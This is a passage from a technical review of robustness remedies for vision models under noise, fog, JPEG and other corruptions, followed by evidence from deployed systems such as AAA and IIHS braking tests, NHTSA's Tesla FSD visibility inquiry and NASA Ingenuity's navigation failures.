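The method greatly improved performance under noise without reducing it on clean images, but it made the network much more vulnerable to JPEG compression. With the Xception-41 backbone, the score under JPEG fell from 38.5 to 15.7, which would rule the method out for a camera that sends heavily compressed video. Kamann and colleagues explain that blur smears outlines and JPEG adds false ones, so relying on shape doesn't help a network handle either.

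They tested this explanation by replacing one class at a time with its average colour. The network trained on ordinary images then found 25% of car pixels, and the one trained with Painting-by-Numbers found 79%. For buildings, which have no typical shape, the figures were 89% and 51%. These results support the explanation that the network trained with Painting-by-Numbers relied more on shape. However, random colours also train a network to ignore brightness and hue, which could explain much of the gain in the third row even if its use of shape did not change.

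Kamann and colleagues chose the range of $\alpha$ by testing on Gaussian noise. They added no noise to the training images, but choosing the range this way fits the method to one of the test corruptions, and probably to similar kinds of noise too.

### Keeping labels aligned with altered images

Painting-by-Numbers recolours pixels without moving them, so the labels stay correct. Style transfer also leaves boxes and masks usable if it preserves the outlines. Many augmentations for classifiers move pixels, which doesn't affect a label like "cat" but can invalidate labels that contain positions.

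Even a small rotation can make a bounding box too loose. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 20 pixels wide and 60 high, and the image turns by 10 degrees. An upright box around the four rotated corners measures about 30 by 63 pixels. If the pedestrian is roughly elliptical, a tight box would measure only 22 by 59. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.70, so a detector trained on the larger one would learn to draw boxes that fail COCO's stricter thresholds.

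AugMix creates another problem if one of the copies it blends has shifted. In a photo of a bus, a shift of 20 pixels makes the blend show two faint buses, and the original bounding box fits only one. Leaving out the operations that move pixels avoids this.

A mask has to rotate with its image, and the software must not average neighbouring labels the way it averages neighbouring colours. In the usual Cityscapes numbering, road is 0, pavement is 1 and building is 2. Averaging along a border between road and building would label a strip of pixels as pavement.

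For optical flow, the arrows have to change as well as move. If the same rotation, enlargement or mirroring $A$ applies to both frames, the new flow $u'$ follows from the old flow $u$ by

$$u'(Ax) = A\,u(x)$$

A car that moves 10 pixels to the right moves 10 to the left after the images are mirrored, and 15 to the right after they are enlarged by 50%. Mirroring the positions of the flow vectors without reversing their horizontal direction would make this car's label wrong by 20 pixels. Mirroring a stereo pair also requires swapping the left and right images, because otherwise the disparity has the wrong sign.

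Changing the colour or texture of images keeps the flow labels correct but can remove the matches between frames that a flow model needs. If two successive frames were stylised with different paintings, the same patch of road would look different in each. Using one painting for both frames reduces this problem, although style transfer may still render a moving surface slightly differently in each frame.

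### Labels from recorded bad weather

Training on real bad-weather images avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but the images need labels. Gohari and colleagues labeled them with SAM 3, which is too slow to run in a car but can process stored images. A faster detector can then learn from the boxes SAM 3 produces.

Sampling two images per second from each of the car's five cameras gave 156,345 images. SAM 3 labelled all but the 750 reserved for testing, and YOLOv8 was then retrained on the labelled images. YOLOv8's AP, averaged over the 24 combinations of route and condition, rose from 34.2 to 50.2. SAM 3 scored 56.1, so retraining closed nearly three quarters of the gap between the two models without slowing YOLOv8.

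People drew the test boxes by hand. If SAM 3 had labelled the test images too, YOLOv8 would have scored higher for reproducing SAM 3's mistakes. But the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, so a training image may have been taken half a second before or after a test image. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car moves only about 7 metres in that time, so both images may show the same parked cars. Images from a drive on a new route would be a stricter test.

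The control was YOLOv8 without retraining, so the comparison combines the effects of learning about bad weather with those of learning about these cameras, roads and labelling rules. The largest gain, 32.7 points, came on the residential route in direct sunlight, which suggests that weather was not its main cause, although glare may have contributed. Retraining may also have raised YOLOv8's confidence, which would increase its AP because the scoring discards every box with confidence below 0.5. Retraining a second copy on the same number of SAM 3-labelled images from good conditions would help isolate the effect of weather. The published averages leave out the only recording in good light, so they don't show whether clean performance changed.

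### Adapting a detector to each image

Test-time adaptation needs neither labels nor advance knowledge of the corruption. Many methods reduce the network's uncertainty about the image in front of it. For box $i$ with probability $p_{i,k}$ for class $k$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9. Reducing entropy raises the probability of the more likely class, whether or not that class is correct.

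VLOD-TTA, the method that Belal and colleagues propose for text-prompted detectors, therefore gives more weight to boxes that agree with their neighbours. It groups overlapping boxes with the same predicted class. If $n_i$ is the size of the group that contains box $i$, the method minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = n_i^{1.1}$$

In the earlier example of a missed detection, 167 weak boxes covered a real person and 45 were for a dog that was not there. If each cluster forms one group, the person's boxes receive 79% of the total weight under plain entropy and 94% under this formula.

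For each class, the method also starts with 16 phrases written by ChatGPT, such as "a parked bicycle". It keeps the four that best match the image and combines their average score with the detector's original score. The detector makes one small update to a set of added weights, predicts, and then resets the weights. The reset keeps a bad update from affecting later images, but it also prevents the detector from building on earlier updates during a long drive through fog.

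On COCO-C, VLOD-TTA raised Grounding DINO's average AP from 20.6 to 26.2. AP rose most on pixelated images, from 5.3 to 19.7, and on foggy images it rose from 44.2 to 48.2. An earlier method, which runs a second copy of the detector as a teacher, reached an average of 26.0 but took about a third longer per image.

Most of this benefit may not require the weighting or the choice of wordings. For YOLO-World, Belal and colleagues also tested plain entropy with the same kind of added weights. The table gives AP on COCO-C, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

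| Severity | No adaptation | Plain entropy | VLOD-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 |

Plain entropy accounts for more than half the average gain. It did slightly better than VLOD-TTA on frosted-glass blur at severity 1, Gaussian noise at severity 3 and elastic transform at severity 4. In 35 of the 75 settings, VLOD-TTA was behind, or ahead by no more than half a point, and differences that small may be due to chance. VLOD-TTA's advantage was clearer on nearly clean images. Under the mildest brightness change, plain entropy lowered AP from 36.7 to 36.2, while VLOD-TTA raised it to 38.2.

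On ordinary Cityscapes images, average AP rose from 18.8 to 19.4, but AP fell from 17.8 to 16.5 for people and from 6.3 to 1.9 for riders. YOLO-World often labels a rider as a person, and the adaptation increased its confidence in these wrong labels. A driving team that checked only the average would miss the drop in two of the classes it most needs to detect.

Adaptation also cut YOLO-World's speed from 89 to 20 images per second and raised Grounding DINO's time per image from 211 to 532 milliseconds. On Cityscapes, enlarging the input image helped far more than adaptation did. Increasing it from 640 to 1,024 pixels on each side raised YOLO-World's AP from 18.8 to 28.5 without adaptation, and VLOD-TTA then added 2.7 points.

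### Stabilising a network over video

A camera usually records the same object in many successive frames, so a network can use earlier frames to fill in for a damaged one. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, added small adapters for this purpose to networks that normally process each frame separately. An adapter mixes a feature's current value $z_t$ with its own previous output $\tilde z_{t-1}$:

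$$\tilde z_t = \beta z_t + (1-\beta)\,\tilde z_{t-1}$$

Suppose a feature is 1 wherever there is a cyclist, and $\beta$ is 0.25. If noise reduces the feature to 0 for one frame, the output falls only to 0.75. But when the cyclist leaves, the output also falls slowly, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 over three frames, so a trace of the cyclist remains. A second small network therefore compares the current frame with the previous one and chooses $\beta$ separately for each feature and location. A more elaborate version can also take values from neighbouring positions, to follow moving objects.

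Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the change between successive outputs. If $\lambda$ is too large, repeating the first output for every frame gives the lowest loss, as with the constant flow model, which was perfectly stable but useless. Dutson and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is below 1/2, a perfectly accurate model cannot lower its loss by changing its output. Moving the output of one frame a distance $e$ from the truth adds $e$ to the error. It shortens the steps to the two neighbouring frames by at most $e$ each, so the penalty falls by at most $2\lambda e$, which is less than $e$. They used $\lambda = 0.2$ in their corruption tests.

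For segmentation, they attached adapters to a DeepLabv3+ network with a MobileNet backbone and used video from a computer game. They first trained the network on this kind of footage, then froze it and trained only the adapters. They report that mIoU under impulse noise rose from 0.05 to 0.40.

That is a very large gain, but the adapters were trained on impulse noise, the corruption used in the test, and the control network was not. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from retaining information about earlier frames and how much came from that training.

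Another experiment in the same study includes the missing control. The task was to remove noise from RobustSpring videos with added rain or snow. Quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better), and flicker is the change between output frames.

| Trained on the weather | Quality, rain (dB) | Flicker, rain | Quality, snow (dB) | Flicker, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4 | 152 | 18.6 | 262 |
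| Adapters only | 28.6 | 58 | 31.3 | 59 |
| Network only, no adapters | 32.2 | 71 | 34.3 | 67 |
| Both | 32.6 | 58 | 35.2 | 59 |

Retraining the ordinary network on the same weather improved quality more than the adapters did. The adapters' main advantage was steadier output. They are also useful when a network is too large to retrain.

Steadier output can be slightly less accurate. Adapters trained on impulse noise reduced flicker in Depth Anything v2, a single-image depth estimator, from 6.8 to 5.0 but raised its relative depth error from 0.047 to 0.056.

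### Restoring the image first

A restoration network is trained to turn a foggy or noisy image into a clean one before detection. It can't recover detail that the fog has removed completely, but it can make the image look more like the detector's training images.

In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) placed five existing restorers in front of RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, without retraining any of them. They tested the combinations on PASCAL VOC images with simulated fog and on RTTS, a collection of real foggy photographs. The last row shows RT-DETR trained on simulated fog and used without a restorer.

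| Restorer | AP, simulated fog | AP, real fog | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.24 | 41.60 | 54.1 |
| ConvIR | 74.97 | 41.67 | 16.8 |
| PHATNet | 73.17 | 38.36 | 24.9 |
| Histoformer | 75.20 | 41.55 | 1.5 |
| DCPT | 76.61 | 39.72 | 12.1 |
| MoceIR | 75.76 | 39.09 | 2.1 |
| None, trained on simulated fog | 76.09 | 41.74 | 54.1 |

Four restorers helped in simulated fog, but none gained more than 0.1 AP points in real fog. DCPT, the best in simulation, lowered AP by 1.9 points on the real photographs. Training the detector on simulated fog raised AP by 2.9 points in simulation but only 0.1 in real fog. This training didn't slow the detector down, while every restorer cut its speed by more than half.

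The AP values need checking. For RT-DETR without a restorer in real fog, the study reports an average AP of 41.6 over the ten COCO thresholds, with 46.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 28.5 at 0.75. AP can't rise as the threshold becomes stricter, so the average could be at most 37.4. The columns may be mislabelled. The comparison between restorers probably still holds, because no restorer raised any of the three scores by more than 0.2 points in real fog.

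On a harder collection of images with fog, rain and snow, RT-DETR reached an AP of 3.8 without restoration and at most 4.5 with any of three restorers. Training it on the collection's own degraded images raised its AP to 8.2. Nguyen and Le's detector also trains on degraded images, but it repairs the features inside the network instead of the image. It reached an AP of 10.8 on this collection and 43.5 in real fog, at 32 images per second.

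### Gains on unseen and familiar corruptions

Some of the gains in these trials are stronger evidence than others of how a remedy would perform on a new corruption. The table lists the closest exposure each remedy had to its test conditions.

| Remedy | Contact with the test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised and ordinary images | None intended, but stylised street images are noisy | mPC on Cityscapes from 12.2 to 17.2 |
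| Painting-by-Numbers | Settings chosen on Gaussian noise | mIoU under noise from 24.4 to 40.2, under JPEG from 30.2 to 20.5 |
| VLOD-TTA | Each test image, without its labels | AP on COCO-C from 20.6 to 26.2 |
| SAM 3 labels | Training on the same recordings | AP from 34.2 to 50.2 |
| Stabilising adapters | Training on the tested corruption | mIoU under impulse noise from 0.05 to 0.40 |
| RT-DETR trained on degraded images | Training on the same mix of weather | AP from 3.8 to 8.2 |

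The last three remedies suit an operator who knows the conditions in advance, such as a bus company on a foggy coast. Their results don't predict performance under a fault absent from training. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on several distortions still did badly on new ones, and training on one type did not improve performance on others.

The first three give better evidence about unfamiliar corruptions, though even an average over many corruptions can hide a loss on one of them. Painting-by-Numbers raised average mIoU across all 16 corruptions from about 40 to 46, despite the large drop under JPEG. Accuracy could also drop under a corruption outside the test set.

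Faults can also combine in ways that training did not cover. For noise removal, Dutson and colleagues joined two adapters, one trained on JPEG compression and one on impulse noise, without further training. Image quality was 28.4 dB when compression came before the noise and 25.3 dB when it came after. The joined adapters beat the unmodified network in both cases, but they did worse in the order usually found in real cameras, where sensor noise arises before compression.

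## Records of deployed systems

Researchers judged the remedies above by scores such as AP and mIoU. A deployed system combines the vision model with a controller, often other sensors and sometimes a human driver, and its users care whether it stops or lands safely. Track tests, a crash investigation and two troubled flights on Mars provide some evidence of how such systems behave when their cameras supply too little usable information.

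### Emergency braking in simulated rain

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver assistance on a closed course with simulated moderate to heavy rain. CarPro reported that AAA's partner was the research centre of the Automobile Club of Southern California. Cars with automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver does not, hit a stopped vehicle in their lane in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h), according to AAA's press release, reprinted in Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). At 35 mph (56 km/h), they hit it in 33% of runs, DBusiness reported. Cars with lane keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time.

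The higher collision rate at 35 mph could occur even if the detector had the same AP at both speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 17 metres from 35 mph. If rain delays braking until the car is 15 metres from the other vehicle, it stops in time from 25 mph, but from 35 mph it hits the vehicle at about 21 km/h.

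Like an artificial corruption, simulated rain leaves the road and the target unchanged. It also acts before the camera records the image, so the test includes the camera's optics and exposure control. But the published rates combine several cars, so one poor system could account for many of the collisions. A late reaction and a complete failure to detect the vehicle also count as the same result.

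### Pedestrian braking in the dark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at night. A dummy in various outfits crossed the track as each car approached at 25 mph. The crossing had either no road lighting, 10 lux or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends, according to Safety+Health.

The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in most runs. CarExpert reports that the Forester stopped completely in all but one run. In that run, the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of light, and the car still slowed by more than 80%.

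Carsales reports that some systems did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips than when it wore plain black. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that some carmakers need to adjust their systems. The strips may cause trouble because a few bright bands on a dark figure look unlike the pedestrians in the training images, but a collision on a track can't confirm this. Because the strips are part of the scene and not a corruption of the image, no benchmark that adds noise or blur to daylight photographs would have revealed the problem.

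Cars with automatic pedestrian braking have a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall, according to IIHS research. On unlit roads at night, however, Cicchino of IIHS found no difference in the odds of a pedestrian crash between cars with and without the system, as RevZilla reports. Detectors tested on recorded images also did worst at night. The crash comparison covers ordinary driving by many people, unlike a track test, but it doesn't show whether the camera, another sensor or the braking logic was responsible for the result on unlit roads.

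### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires the driver to supervise it. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into four crashes with FSD engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that about 2.4 million vehicles had the software.

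NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the same fatal one, and lists six more incidents to examine.

NHTSA first asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Since the upgrade, it has asked whether FSD detects when its camera view has degraded and warns the driver in time. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection" system for this purpose when it began to drop radar in mid-2021.

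The documents mix reported events with preliminary findings and with claims by Tesla.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nine crashes occurred in reduced visibility with FSD engaged | Crash reports from Tesla and other reports that NHTSA has counted |
| FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or warned only immediately before the crash | NHTSA's preliminary finding from the crashes it reviewed |
| In further crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA's reading of Tesla's responses |
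| A later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
| "Direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla's public claim, which NHTSA has asked it to document |
| Tesla may have reported too few crashes | NHTSA's inference from gaps in Tesla's data |

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, still calls the failure an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how far FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answer would be direct evidence of how much visibility matters. NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

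Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for at least one of them to 23 September. The analysis was apparently still open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it as current.

The letter defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle cannot clear, and says that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. The inquiry therefore mostly concerns conditions that were not in the AAA and IIHS tests.

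### When to warn the driver

A system that warns of poor visibility has to balance missed warnings against false ones. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. If the system catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones, it gives about ten false alarms for every correct one, and drivers will soon ignore it. A higher threshold might reduce false alarms to 0.1% of clear minutes but miss 40% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of alarms would then be correct.

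NHTSA has asked Tesla for the counts needed to work out this balance, and about any changes it made to reduce false braking. In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert could leave a driver unprepared even if the software recognised the fog.

The danger of a missed detection also depends on what drivers expect of the system, which an object detector's score does not measure. The letter quotes a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether the claim is accurate. A driver who believed it might watch the road less carefully in fog, which would make the same missed detection more dangerous.

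### A lost image on Ingenuity's Flight 6

Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, carried an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Estimates based on it alone drift, much as visual odometry does. PetaPixel's *NASA’s Mars Ingenuity Drone Almost Crashed Due to Camera Glitch* (2021) quotes chief pilot Håvard Grip's explanation that a downward-facing camera therefore corrected the estimates, using 30 images per second. For each image, the navigation software followed three steps:

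1. It read the timestamp to find out when the camera had taken the image.
2. It predicted where known features of the ground should appear at that moment.
3. It compared these positions with the actual ones and used the differences to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude, which is the direction in which the helicopter is tilted and turned.

About 54 seconds into the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, a glitch in image delivery lost one image. More seriously, NASA explains, all later images arrived with inaccurate timestamps. The software therefore used the wrong times to predict where features should appear. When the features did not match, it tried to correct errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to swing back and forth. IEEE Spectrum reports that it tilted by more than 20 degrees and drew spikes of power, but landed safely within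 about five metres of its target.

These invented figures illustrate how a small timing error could have this effect. If every timestamp is wrong by one frame, or 1/30 of a second, the position estimate of a helicopter flying at 4 metres per second is off by about 13 centimetres, which would do little harm if the error stayed constant. But if the helicopter is also tilting at 20 degrees per second, its attitude estimate is off by about 0.7 degrees, and that error changes direction whenever the tilting does. A false correction can therefore cause a new movement, which leads to another false correction.

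In NASA's account, the problem was not blur or noise. The closest benchmark tests use damaged video streams for optical flow and delays between sensors for SLAM. Even these usually run on fixed recordings, which cannot reproduce the feedback on Flight 6, where each wrong estimate affected the controls and therefore the next images.

### Too little texture on Flight 72

Ingenuity had an accident on Flight 72 over steep, relatively featureless ripples of sand. NASA had designed the helicopter's tracker for flat, pebble-covered ground, which has many distinctive points. According to NASA, the most likely cause was that the sand had too little texture for the navigation system. Grip cautioned that, without witnesses or a flight recorder, the available data also allowed other explanations.

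The likely failure starts when the software finds few features to track between images of smooth sand. Small errors in locating those features then have more effect, so the motion estimates become less reliable and the controller has poor information for steering and landing.

A simple model shows how texture affects precision. Suppose the software estimates the sideways shift of a patch of $n$ pixels, the brightness changes by $g$ grey levels from one pixel to the next, and each image has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error in the estimated shift is

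$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2}}{g\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 pixels, a noise level of 2 and a brightness change of 10, the error is about 0.03 pixels. On smoother ground, where the brightness change is only 0.5, the same noise produces an error of 0.57 pixels. On rippled ground, brightness changes across a long, straight ripple but hardly at all along it, so the camera may detect movement across the ripple but miss movement along it.

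Flight 72 is therefore an example of too little scene texture, not of image corruption. Even a sharp, noise-free photograph of smooth sand would contain few points to track. Denoising would not add any, but a different sensor or a route over rockier ground might have helped. A benchmark that corrupts images of textured streets cannot test for this weakness, because the clean images contain enough features.

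### Finding the vision model's share

The nine FSD crashes are serious enough to investigate, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven with FSD in fog and glare. The rate would be nine per million miles if that distance were 1 million miles, but only 0.09 per million if it were 100 million. The total of 3.2 million vehicles can't replace the mileage, because it includes cars whose owners may rarely use FSD or rarely drive in fog.

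NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model. These figures would be enough to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not a rate for poor visibility unless Tesla can also report how many of those miles were driven in fog, glare or dust. Even then, a fair comparison with human drivers would need their crash rate on similar roads in similar conditions.

It can also be hard to establish which system was in control. NHTSA's letter includes any crash in which FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds, so the driver may have taken over well before the impact. Digital Trends describes a crash in California on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the software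 was active or that poor visibility played any part.

Outsiders often cannot check the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, leaving no public version. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla requested confidentiality for marked information about eight incidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also ask how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

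NHTSA has requested video, vehicle logs and FSD's planned path for each crash, which could help investigators locate the fault. The vision system is a likely cause if FSD never detected the car ahead, but if FSD detected the car and did not brake, the fault is probably in planning or control. Engineers could also replay the video with the glare reduced to see whether detection improves. This would apply the controlled change of an artificial corruption test to a real failure.
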